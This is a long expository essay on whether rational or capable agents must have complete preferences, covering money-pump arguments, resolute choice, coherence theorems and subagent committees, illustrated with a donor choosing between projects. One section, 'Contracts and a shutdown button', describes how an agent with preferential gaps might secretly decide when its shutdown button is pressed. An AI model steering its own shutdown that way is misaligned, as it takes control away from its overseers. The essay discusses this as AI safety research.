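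His reply is partly fair, but it also shows that the principle has little to do with her preferences. She can apply her method for judging gambles to her own uncertain behaviour. Suppose that at step 1 of the four-step pump she thinks she is equally likely to take A−− at step 2 or to go on and fund the reserve. At a weight of 0.4, going on has an expected score of 5.42 and paying has 4.92. At 0.6, the scores are 5.38 for going on and 5.88 for paying. So she has no preference between the two. She prefers to pay only if she thinks the chance that she would take A−− is above about 93 per cent.

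The professor pays the dean because she prefers the result of paying to the result she expects if she refuses. The donor has no such preference unless she is almost sure she will choose badly. Her preferences have gaps, but those gaps require her to pay only if the precaution principle holds.

Gustafsson also offers a quicker argument for a more general principle, *precautionary backward induction*. Under this principle, an agent shouldn't go on if doing so could rationally lead to something less preferred than stopping, and couldn't rationally lead to anything more preferred. Going on would then have a possible downside and no possible upside. He admits this argument is slightly less conclusive.

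The larger park, Project D, shows why. It scores (5.4, 5.4), and the donor has a gap between it and each of A and B. Suppose she can fund it now, or wait and then choose among A, B and a slightly worse park at (5.3, 5.4). She prefers D to the worse park and prefers neither A nor B to D, so under the general principle she should not wait. But if she thinks she is equally likely to choose each of the three, waiting gives average scores of about 5.43 on health and 5.47 on woodland, so by her own method she prefers waiting to D.

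The same conflict over Negative Dominance arises here, with her own later choice replacing the coin toss. Someone who gives up that principle, as Francis and Gustafsson do, can't assume that a gamble has no advantage merely because none of its possible outcomes is preferred. The four-step pump avoids this difficulty because it needs only the narrower principle. When the later choice is between X− and a single alternative Y, a mixture of the two can score higher than X at every weight only if Y does so by itself, in which case the principle wouldn't apply.

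### How agents with gaps would behave

Gustafsson's 2022 money pump would be a poor forecast of behaviour if taken as one. In 2025, he published *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness* in *Theory and Decision*.

Suppose several donors hold the clinic and compare each offer only with what they have. All of them refuse A− and A−− because they prefer A. A donor who keeps what she has whenever she lacks a preference also refuses both reserves and ends up with A. A donor who accepts whenever she lacks a preference takes the reserve at step 3 and ends up with B. A donor who tosses a fair coin in such cases gets B half the time, A a quarter of the time and B− a quarter of the time, and the broker collects his fee only when she gets B−. The donor who looks ahead and follows the precaution principle pays every time.

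If losses of this kind push an agent to change at all, it could become less cautious and still keep the gaps in its preferences. The pump therefore gives much less support to the claim that capable agents will have complete preferences than to the claim that they should.

### What depends on completeness

If the argument succeeds, the donor needs only a method for ranking projects when she compares them, such as a single exact weight. Gustafsson notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had a similar idea in 1944, requiring only that a person be able to say which of two things she prefers when presented with them. Peter Wakker objected in 2010 that completeness also covers pairs of prospects that nobody could ever choose between. Gustafsson thinks he can treat preferences over these pairs like other preferences that have no practical use.

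Completeness also has a special place in his book because his arguments for the other axioms build on it:

| Axiom | Other axioms its money-pump argument relies on |
|---|---|
| Completeness | None |
| Transitivity | Completeness |
| Independence | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity and independence |

Even with all this help, he finds only something that is "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

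Gustafsson's argument for transitivity depends partly on completeness. Preferences can violate transitivity in four ways. An agent may have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. She may regard A as at least as good as B and B as at least as good as C, but have a preferential gap between A and C. She may prefer A to B and B to C, but be indifferent between A and C. Or she may prefer A to B, but be indifferent between B and C and between A and C. Gustafsson has a separate money pump against cyclic preferences, which comes before his argument for completeness in the book. He rules out the second pattern only by appealing to completeness, and then constructs new pumps for the last two.

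So if the Precaution Money Pump fails, Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences can still succeed, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity each lose a premise. An agent with gaps can still satisfy all three axioms, as the donor does.

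## Resolute choice and following a plan as an escape

Gustafsson's forcing pump works only if, at each step, the donor ignores what she has already given up. Decision-tree separability requires this, and defenders of resolute choice reject it. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) derives the orthodox principles of ranking and independence from several plausible conditions on choice over time. He then argues that these conditions can conflict, and that weakening them to avoid the conflict removes the usual foundations of the theory.

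Resolute choice is easiest to see in someone who violates independence. Suppose she prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. Suppose a draw then gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a choice between the certain $1 million and the even chance of $3 million. Before the draw, she prefers planning to take the even chance, which gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. But if she wins the draw, she prefers the certain $1 million.

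A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would abandon the plan and may pay someone to bind her to it, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. A resolute chooser carries out the plan without being bound. *Connections*, a later chapter of McClennen's book, presents resolute choice as a solution to this problem for people who evaluate options in ways that conflict with expected utility theory.

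Following the plan is awkward after the draw, when she has to turn down something she prefers. The donor is in a better position because she has no preference to go against when the broker makes the later offers.

### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resoluteness in the literature, three of them in McClennen's own writings from different years:

| Version | What happens once the agent adopts a plan |
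|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She follows it even if she prefers not to |
| Revision | Her preferences change, so that she prefers to follow it |
| Constraint | She can no longer depart from it |
| Second-order | She also wants to be steadfast, and this overrides her other preferences |
| Fine-grained | She counts an outcome reached by sticking to the plan as a different outcome, and prefers it |
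| Conservative | She follows it unless she prefers not to |

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's overall preference, as the counter-preferential version requires. David Gauthier defended such choices by arguing that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. The professor could say this about a plan to refuse all the dean's offers. But by the time the dean offers her the assistant post, she can no longer choose never to have made the plan. Her only alternative to following it is to take the assistant post, which she prefers.

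The constraint version misdescribes most plans, since people can usually break the plans they make. If the professor could bind herself to a plan, that would be an extra option at the start, and the dean could make it too expensive to use. The second-order version turns into the fine-grained one, because if she wants to be steadfast, that desire belongs among her overall preferences.

### Changing one's preferences to fit the plan

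Under the revision version, the donor adopts a plan to refuse all four offers and comes to prefer A, the original clinic, to anything the broker might offer. She then keeps A without difficulty.

Gustafsson replies that an agent who has to give up her preferences to escape exploitation has conceded that something was wrong with them. He calls this "a victory for money-pump arguments". He isn't troubled by evidence that real people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely, because people who change their preferences to stop the losses have learned the argument's lesson.

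The concession is limited. To prefer A to both reserves, the donor has to rule out weights on health of 0.5 or less, but she could stay undecided among weights from 0.51 to 0.6, and so would still have gaps between other pairs of projects. However, Gustafsson could build a new pump around any of those gaps, and the donor would have to revise her preferences again.

He also argues that revising one's preferences, like committing oneself in advance, is an option added to the original problem. That problem holds the donor's preferences fixed, so a donor who can change them at will faces a different one.

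### Following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it

The conservative version, which Gustafsson traces to Rabinowicz in 1995, leaves the donor's preferences alone. Suppose she plans to refuse all four offers and treats it as irrational to abandon a plan unless she prefers to:

| Step | What she compares | Her preference | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A and B− | None | Keeps A, as planned |
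| 3 | B and A | None | Goes on, as planned |
| 2 | A−− and A | A | Goes on |
| 1 | A− and A | A | Goes on |

She ends up with A and never chooses against a preference. The precaution principle no longer applies at step 3, because it relied on her being free to choose B− at step 4.

This works for any agent with gaps, as long as she prefers no other plan's result to that of the plan she starts with. Any option she can reach later was available all along, so if she would later prefer it to the plan, she would have preferred it at the start and wouldn't have chosen the plan. (If chance events come in between, the argument also needs independence.) The professor can't use this method, because for every contract she might plan to get, there is another she prefers. When the dean offers her the assistant post, she prefers it to sticking to her plan, so the conservative version lets her take it.

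Gustafsson's objection concerns step 4. When the donor made her plan, she didn't prefer A to B−. Her only reason not to plan on B− was that she could get B, which she prefers to B−. By step 4 she has turned down B, so that reason no longer applies. If she now takes B−, her refusal of B looks like a mistake, but she can't undo that refusal, and it doesn't make B− worse than A.

Gustafsson's argument works as long as taking B− wouldn't be a mistake, even if keeping A wouldn't be one either. So it isn't enough for the donor to follow her plans out of habit. Rabinowicz stresses that an agent may rationally *expect* to follow her plans, but Gustafsson finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz also thinks it irrational to break them. If breaking them isn't irrational, the precaution principle still forbids the donor to go on at step 3, even if she has never broken a plan.

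### Plans and sunk costs

Gustafsson would say that a donor who refuses B− because she once turned down B is honouring a sunk cost. People who honour sunk costs are usually criticised for giving up something better, as when someone sits through a dull film because she paid for the ticket. The donor gives up nothing she prefers, since she has no preference between A and B−. Her past choice only decides between options that her preferences don't rank. This is a good defence against the charge of foolishness, but it doesn't explain why accepting B− would be irrational.

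Robert Nozick suggested in 1993 that a tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. Someone who knows she has this tendency can buy theatre tickets in advance to make sure she goes out on a cold evening. Similarly, the donor benefits from a tendency to keep to her plans. But departing from a useful tendency is not necessarily irrational.

Michael Bratman offers a more direct reason for sticking to a plan. People have limited time and attention, and they coordinate around decisions that they don't keep reopening. This applies well to someone choosing a career, but less well to the donor, who knows every score and has to answer a new offer at each step anyway. In later work, Bratman also argued that someone who cares about governing her own life over time has a reason not to drift between options she can't compare. This would give the donor a reason to stick to her plan at step 4, but only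 if she cared about something besides health and woodland. Bratman does not support the strongest, counter-preferential kind of resoluteness, and Gustafsson cites him against it.

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou argues that rationality can allow incomplete and even cyclic preferences while still protecting people from self-defeating patterns of choice. On a view like this, taking B− at step 4 is a mistake because it completes such a pattern. That matches what most people would say about the donor's loss, but it makes her earlier choices relevant, which separability rules out. Both sides agree that she loses but disagree about which choice was the mistake, so pointing to the loss can't settle the dispute.

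### What an agent may care about

The fine-grained version is meant to respect separability. Suppose the donor sees "B− after turning down B" as a different outcome from B− alone, and likes it less than A. At step 4 she then has an ordinary preference about an outcome she can still reach, so she keeps A.

Without limits, this move would excuse any agent. The discussion under *There are no coherence theorems* includes the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of swaps. Nobody can tell whether an agent has lost anything without assuming something about what it cares about.

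Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He then argues that rationality requires indifference between A− and "A− when one could have kept A". At the time of the choice, A is no longer available, and he sees no reason to care about having missed it or about having made a plan. He says it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but it needn't be irrational once that free option is gone.

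The economist Mark Machina used the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, to argue that the past can matter. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers giving her the treat to tossing again, although she had no preference for Abigail before the toss. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat given fairly and a treat given unfairly are different outcomes. He thinks it is rational to care about fairness, but not to care about having stuck to a plan for its own sake.

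This goes beyond consistency, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would put no limits on what people may want. He cites Broome's argument that without some such limits the requirements of rationality would have no force. But money pumps are appealing because they seem to show that an agent fails by its own standards. An agent who sincerely cares about being steadfast doesn't fail by its own standards when it keeps A, so Gustafsson has to criticise what it cares about. His argument is stronger against the donor, who has only two ends, neither of which is steadfastness.

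### What the cited theorems state

AI safety researchers had meanwhile been discussing the predictive claim, that capable agents will have complete preferences. Many writers attributed this to "coherence theorems". In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem says that an agent must either act like a maximiser of expected utility or be liable to follow dominated plans. The post goes through the results that people usually cite:

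| Result | What it states | Why it doesn't rule out gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when an expected utility function represents them | Completeness is one of the axioms |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given | It doesn't concern dominated plans |
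| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation result of this kind | It doesn't concern dominated plans |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or who updates them wrongly, will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
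| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no possible circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it concerns dominated policies. But it doesn't apply to the donor, whose preferences are incomplete. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility theory from the avoidance of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

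Several commenters objected to the title. They said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem, and that one might as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, as long as they didn't claim that a theorem rules out gaps in an agent's preferences.

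One commenter offered a small theorem about an agent that puts a single price on every possible swap. If the agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, and no series of swaps can take its money and return it to where it started, then it must be paid to move from Z back to X. The theorem does derive a conclusion from the absence of money pumps, but an agent with such prices already has complete preferences, and the donor has no single price for swapping the clinic for the reserve.

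### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it disprefers to one it has turned down. In the broker's original scheme, a donor who swaps A for B has turned down A, so the policy forbids her from then taking A−, and she stays with the reserve.

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made her choose against a preference. Thornley proves that it never does if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers she will get, and she can use backward induction.

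1. She knew that turning down X would lead to this choice. She wouldn't have done so if she preferred X to both Y and Z, so there is at least one of them to which she doesn't prefer X.
2. Suppose the policy now makes her act against a preference. It must rule out one option, say Y, because she prefers X to it, and leave her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z.
3. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity she prefers X to Z.
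4. She therefore prefers X to both remaining options, which contradicts the first step.

For example, suppose the choice at the broker's second step were between A− and a poor reserve scoring (3, 6). The donor prefers A− to this reserve at every weight. The policy would forbid A−, leaving her with the reserve. But she prefers A to both, so she would never have given up A.

The policy also protects her from the forcing pump, as Thornley points out in a footnote to the LessWrong version of the post. If she refuses A− at step 1, she can't take A−− at step 2. If she refuses B at step 3, she can't take B− at step 4. She therefore ends up with A or B, whichever she likes, and the broker gets nothing. Unlike the conservative version, the policy doesn't require her to have made a plan.

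It also covers the case where the status quo rule failed, in which the donor can fund the clinic today or wait a month. If she waits, she has turned down A, so she must then fund the reserve rather than the slightly worse clinic.

### Sweetened offers, bad luck and surprises

The status quo rule also makes the donor miss improvements, as Thornley's footnote points out. If the broker offers to swap her A for B, and then B for A+, a clinic slightly better than A, she refuses the first swap and keeps A when she could have had A+.

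Read literally, Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this either. At the first offer she hasn't turned anything down, so she may keep A. She can fix this by also counting an option as turned down if her present choice would rule it out. Keeping A would rule out A+, so she must accept the first swap, and may then take either B or A+.

Missing an improvement may be less serious than paying for nothing. Gustafsson counts only the second as exploitation, because even an agent with complete preferences can be unable to avoid the first. Suppose someone offers her an endless series of ever larger gifts, but takes them all back and charges a fee if she never stops accepting. Wherever she stops, she could have had more.

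A commenter on LessWrong found a more serious flaw in the policy. Suppose the donor gives up A for an even gamble between a large clinic at (12, 3) and a small one at (6, 3). The gamble averages 9 on health, so she prefers it to A. She gets the small clinic, and someone then offers to swap it for A−. She prefers A− to the small clinic, but the original policy forbids her to take it because she turned down A.

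Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down. This may weaken it too much. If the broker tossed an irrelevant coin between his two offers, that would resolve some uncertainty, and the policy would no longer stop the donor from going back to A−. The commenter's suggestion avoids this problem. The donor first rules out any option if she prefers another that is still available, then uses the policy to choose among the rest. She then accepts A− after the unlucky gamble, and refuses it in the broker's scheme whether or not he tosses a coin.

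Surprises can still hurt her, but they can also hurt an agent with complete preferences. In Thornley's example, an agent passes up A because it expects to choose between A− and A+, and then finds that the choice is between A− and A−−. It ends up with A− because it was mistaken about its future options, and completing its preferences wouldn't have helped.

### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson replied in the post's comments that the policy was the conservative approach he had already criticised, and that it gave up separability. He added that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

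Thornley was willing to grant that an agent that has given up A has no reason to rule out A−. But the post targeted the predictive claim, which needs a different version of separability, on which the choices such agents are disposed to make don't depend on options they can no longer reach. Any capable agent that follows the policy is a counterexample, whether or not it is rational. Gustafsson asked why artificial agents would be less likely than others to consider only the options they can still reach. Thornley replied that most people don't choose that way either, and that artificial agents might be better at remembering what they had turned down. Gustafsson responded that many people may be irrational.

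Gustafsson and Thornley can both be right, since Gustafsson is defending the normative claim. To rebut the predictive claim, Thornley needs only a workable alternative to complete preferences. The policy is one, although some commenters suspected that an agent following it would eventually behave as if its preferences were complete.

How likely agents are to use the policy depends partly on the resources it requires. One commenter urged Thornley to count the memory it needs and to ask whether an agent could put that memory to better use. Another pointed out that filling gaps might take a hundred times as much thought, and that filling them carelessly can create cycles. The donor already prefers A to A−, so if she decided separately that she preferred B to A and A− to B, her preferences would form a cycle.

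The donor can follow the policy without remembering every clinic she has turned down. If she prefers one rejected clinic to another, she can forget the worse one, because anything she ranks below it she also ranks below the better one. After the first three steps of the forcing pump, she has turned down A−, A−− and B, but needs to remember only A− and B.

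## Fixed exchange rates and contracts between ends, 2017 to 2023

So far the donor has had one grant to place, and the danger was that she would swap it for something worse. Most donors make many grants, so their choices can also be judged together. An agent that trades one end for another at different rates on different occasions could often have got more of both by choosing differently.

### The hospital administrator

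Yudkowsky (2017) develops this idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with an example from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Participants read that Robert, a hospital administrator, could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most got angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that the other spending presumably saves lives too.

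Suppose Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A transplant saves one life for $1 million, while a dialysis machine saves three for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten of these machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To avoid every such mistake, he must make choices consistent with some fixed price per life, funding whatever costs less per life and refusing whatever costs more.

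Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he funds everything below $500,000 per life and nothing above $600,000, and no options lie in between, any price in that range fits his choices equally well. He may just move money around until he can't save anyone else. Large options are harder to fit to a price because his budget can rule them out. For example, he can't afford a programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

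If Robert cares more about children's lives than old people's, he no longer wants to save the greatest number. Yudkowsky uses an example about trading fruit to show that Robert can still be wasteful. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Knowing that she likes apples is enough to see that she has made a mistake.

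Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this argument derives a consistent exchange rate from the absence of waste.

### The donor's two grants

Suppose the donor makes two grants this year and cares only about the total she achieves for health and for woodland. For the first grant she must choose between the clinic, A, and the forest reserve, B. For the second she must choose between the slightly worse clinic, A−, and another reserve just like B.

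| First grant | Second grant | Total (health, woodland) | Weights on health that fit both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A− | (15.8, 6) | About 0.51 to 0.6 |
| A | B | (11, 11) | 0.5 to about 0.51 |
| B | B | (6, 16) | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| B | A− | (10.8, 11) | None |

If she funds B and then A−, she could have had 0.2 more health and the same amount of woodland by funding A and then B. Choosing B over A gives up 5 points of health for 5 of woodland, which makes sense only if health deserves at most 0.5 of the weight. Choosing A− over B gives up 5 points of woodland for 4.8 of health, which makes sense only if health deserves at least 0.51.

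Neither choice went against her preferences, yet she ended up worse off than she could have been, even though no broker, fee or swap was involved. The status quo rule doesn't prevent this loss, because she held neither project beforehand. Thornley's policy would prevent it if she applied the policy to totals. She turned down the chance of (11, 11) when she funded B first, so the policy would then rule out accepting (10.8, 11).

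With more than two grants, the general argument runs as follows:

1. Plot the total for every combination of choices she could make, with health on one axis and woodland on the other.
2. Suppose she can also mix combinations, by tossing coins or by facing the same choices many times. The available totals (or averages) then fill a region with no dents in it.
3. If nothing in this region beats her own total at every weight in her range, there is some weight in the range at which nothing scores higher than her total.
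4. At that weight, the score of the total is the sum of the scores of the separate grants. So each grant must also have been a best choice at that weight, or she could have raised the sum by changing it.

The mixing in step 2 matters because maximality lets the donor choose Project C, the park that scores (5.2, 5.2), even though it isn't best at any weight. If she chooses it twice, she gets (10.4, 10.4), whereas one clinic and one reserve would have given her (11, 11). Repetition therefore adds to the case for Levi's rule, which excludes C from the start.

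The argument also assumes that a point of health is worth the same to the donor every time. If she thinks the first forest reserve in a region matters more than the second, her exchange rate should change with what she has already funded. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he says that Alice may prefer some apples to others. An observer who sees two different rates must then check whether the donor was buying the same thing both times.

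For the donor as described, though, the argument is sound. Over many small grants, she will waste something unless her choices fit a single weight. But she need not have had such a weight before she began, since she could make the first grant on a whim and let it limit the later ones.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In 2019, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that an agent could have gaps in its preferences without wasting anything. He treated such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. The committee follows the status quo rule, since it accepts a swap only if no member objects and otherwise keeps what it has.

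A committee ordering pizza might have one member who wants pepperoni and another who wants mushrooms:

| Pizza | Value to the pepperoni lover | Value to the mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and a pizza with either single topping for one with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Every swap it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of swaps can lead it back to a pizza it gave up.

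The donor needs a committee of two, with one member for each limit of her range. The *health member* gives health a weight of 0.6, and the *woodland member* gives it 0.4. Any preferences without cycles over finitely many options have a committee of this kind, though some need more members than others. With infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite.

Wentworth thought this weakened the predictive claim, because evolution and competition can eliminate wasteful agents without eliminating veto committees. His main example was a financial market, which is very hard to exploit but generally has no utility function. A market's eventual holdings depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on their past trades.

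The committee is a description of behaviour, so it doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences contains several smaller agents. The description is also incomplete. One reader asked what the committee would do if it had no pizza and had to choose between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on how the system works inside.

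### The contract

Wentworth reversed his position four years later. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that a veto committee does follow a dominated plan, because its members could all do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. A single agent could get the same result by committing itself to a policy or changing its own preferences. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to fill them.

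The argument works only if pepperoni and mushroom stay incomparable when one of them is slightly improved. With only the four pizzas in the table, one could treat the two as tied and describe the committee with a single utility function. This changes if there is also a pizza with better pepperoni, worth 1.2 to the pepperoni lover and nothing to the mushroom lover. If the committee has ordinary pepperoni and is offered mushroom, the pepperoni lover vetoes the swap. If it has mushroom and is offered the better pepperoni, the mushroom lover vetoes that. If the committee faces both situations equally often, it could accept both swaps and have mushroom as often as before, with better pepperoni instead of ordinary pepperoni the rest of the time.

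The donor's case works in the same way. Suppose that half the time she holds A− and another funder offers her the reserve, B. The other half of the time she holds B and the funder offers her the clinic, A. She has four possible policies:

| Policy | Results, equally likely | Average (health, woodland) | Woodland member's score | Health member's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A− or B | (5.4, 5.5) | 5.46 | 5.44 |
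| Accept both swaps | B or A | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Accept only the reserve | B or B | (3, 8) | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Accept only the clinic | A− or A | (7.9, 3) | 4.96 | 5.94 |

The members veto both swaps unless they have a contract, under which the health member allows the reserve in return for the woodland member allowing the clinic. She still ends up with B half the time, but she gets A instead of A− the other half, and both members' average scores rise.

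This is the same problem as the two sealed envelopes. Refusing both swaps gives her A− in the first situation and B in the second, while accepting both gives her B in the first and A in the second. She does not prefer the result of accepting in either situation, so someone who judges gambles state by state, as Bales and colleagues do, can allow her to keep her vetoes. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance must tell her to sign, since accepting leaves the chance of B unchanged and turns every A− into an A. The argument for taking the bonus in the envelope therefore also supports signing the contract.

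The loss is only a missed gain, which Gustafsson wouldn't count as exploitation. It still matters for the predictive claim, because competition can favour agents that miss fewer gains.

### Keeping the frequency of the reserve fixed

The two offers will rarely be equally common. Suppose the donor holds B and hears about the clinic two-thirds of the time, and holds A− and hears about the reserve the other third. If she accepts every offer, she ends up with B one-third of the time instead of two-thirds. The woodland member's average score falls from 5.64 to 5.33, so that member won't agree.

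She can solve this by randomising. If she accepts every offer of the reserve but tosses a coin over each offer of the clinic, she moves from B to A one-third of the time and from A− to B one-third of the time. She still ends up with B two-thirds of the time, but in the remaining third she gets A instead of A−. The woodland member's average rises from 5.64 to about 5.67, and the health member's from about 5.29 to 5.33.

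A suitable mixture exists whenever both kinds of offer sometimes come up. Wentworth and Lorell appeal here to the intermediate value theorem, by which a quantity that changes without jumps can't get from one side of a level to the other without passing through it. For the donor, the step goes as follows:

1. Start with a policy of accepting every offer of either kind. If B is exactly as frequent as it was under the vetoes, she can keep this policy.
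2. If B has become rarer, gradually reduce the share of clinic offers that she accepts. When that share reaches zero, she only ever swaps A− for B, so B must be at least as frequent as it was under the vetoes. Somewhere along the way, its frequency matched the original exactly.
3. If B has become more common, gradually reduce the share of reserve offers instead. When that share reaches zero, she only ever swaps B for A, so B can be no more frequent than it was originally. Again there is a matching point on the way.
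4. At the matching point, she moves out of B as often as she moves into it. Some of her A− clinics have therefore become A clinics, and nothing else has changed.

Both members gain, because A beats A− at every weight. The resulting policy is also one that a donor with a single exact weight could follow:

| Which offer is more common | Reserve offers she accepts | Clinic offers she accepts | Weight on health that fits |
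|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | All | All | Anything between 0.5 and about 0.51 |
| The clinic, two to one | All | Half | Exactly 0.5, where A and B tie |
| The reserve, two to one | Half | All | About 0.51, where A− and B tie |

In this sense, the contract completes her preferences. She used to refuse both swaps, which no single weight explains, because every weight favors at least one of them. B scores higher than A− when health's weight is below about 0.51, and A scores higher than B when it is above 0.5. Other contracts would also leave both members better off, so the argument doesn't settle which one they should sign.

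### Contracts and a shutdown button

Wentworth and Lorell's argument targeted a practical proposal in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, that developers could use preferential gaps to keep artificial agents under control. An agent that lacks a preference between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to give up anything to bring about either, so it should not interfere with its shutdown button.

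Wentworth later restated the objection in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose an agent prefers one of two outcomes in which nobody presses the button, and can't rank either against an outcome in which somebody does. It could cause the button to be pressed in some cases where it would otherwise have got the worse outcome, and prevent an equal number of presses in cases where it would then get the better one. People would press the button as often overall, and the agent would do better by its own preferences. But the agent would now decide when they pressed it, and the button was meant to leave that decision to people.

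### When the members can't agree

Wentworth and Lorell offered their argument as a sketch and listed several weaknesses in it. One is that when the members draw up the contract, they foresee the offers well enough to calculate how many to accept, but when they vote, they judge each offer as if no others would follow.

More foresight wouldn't be enough by itself, though. The members would also need a promise they could enforce. Suppose the donor holds A− and everyone knows that an offer of B will come next, followed by an offer of A. The health member would accept B as a step towards A, but the woodland member, who scores B at 6.0 and A at 5.0, would then veto the swap from B to A.

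New information makes such promises harder to keep. Before the offers come, both members gain from the equal-chances contract. Once the donor holds A− and is offered B, the health member knows the swap will cut its score from 5.88 to 5.00 and would prefer to back out. The contract has to bind the members before they learn this, and it has to allow for changes in how common each offer is.

The members may also disagree about how often each offer comes up. Suppose the health member thinks the two offers are equally common, while the woodland member thinks the clinic comes up twice as often as the reserve. If the donor accepts every reserve offer, the health member expects to gain only if the donor also accepts more than 88 per cent of the clinic offers, and the woodland member expects to gain only if the donor accepts fewer than 54 per cent. If the donor accepts fewer reserve offers, both limits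 fall in proportion, so no contract suits both members. This is a serious difficulty for a real committee, or for an agent whose beliefs and values are both imprecise. It doesn't affect the donor, who has one set of beliefs and is unsure only about the weight.

Other critics stressed that contracts are costly to write and enforce, and that bargaining can fail. The donor's members gain only 0.04 and 0.06 per offer from the equal-chances contract, about 1 per cent of their scores. If the contract costs more than that, they are better off with their vetoes. The gain is even smaller if one of the two offers is rare, because the rarer offer limits how often A can replace A−.

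Without enforcement, the members face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. If the woodland member allows the clinic, the health member scores 5.94 by vetoing the reserve and 5.50 by allowing it. If the woodland member vetoes the clinic, those scores fall to 5.44 and 5.00. The woodland member's payoffs are symmetrical. Real partners escape such dilemmas if they expect to deal with each other indefinitely or can bind themselves to the agreement. Members who are close copies of each other, or who can inspect each other's reasoning, might also escape. These conditions are more likely to hold inside one mind than between traders in a market, so the argument is stronger for a person or a program than for the market that first interested Wentworth.

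A commenter on LessWrong raised a different worry, that a contract might oblige someone to act against what they later care about. Before he has children, a man may have no preference between the children he might have. By the logic of the contract, he should agree in advance to exchange his actual children for equally good ones whenever someone adds a trivial reward. He would have good reason not to sign, because he will care about the children he has, and the contract would override that attachment. Some gaps that come with a reluctance to swap may involve this kind of attachment, but the donor's don't, since she cares only about health and woodland and not about which project she holds.

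### Other ways to handle a gap

Thornley mainly replies that the argument counts only against a *myopic veto rule*, under which an agent refuses each offer unless it prefers the offer to what it holds. An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to follow that rule. Thornley and Wentworth also mean different things by lacking a preference. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley notes that for Wentworth an agent lacks a preference between two things if it wouldn't trade either for the other, whereas for Thornley it lacks one if it would sometimes choose each.

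The difference affects how much the donor loses. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference, then in the equal-chances case she gets A− a quarter of the time, B half the time and A a quarter of the time. Her average is (5.45, 5.5), which is halfway from the vetoes to the contract, without any negotiation. If she always accepts when she has no preference, she gets the contract's full benefit, but the same habit cost her a lot when the broker charged for every swap. How well a habit works can depend on which offers come next if it ignores them.

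She does better by looking ahead and comparing whole policies. Of the four in the table above, she prefers accepting both swaps to refusing both, and she has no preference between any two of the three policies other than refusing both. If she picks one of those three and sticks to it, she avoids a dominated plan without a contract or first deciding how much health matters. Sami Petersen makes this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 paper with theorems about such agents. In the discussion below the paper, Petersen says that Wentworth and Lorell can't conclude that every agent that avoids dominated plans maximises a utility function, because they assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps a default unless it prefers something else.

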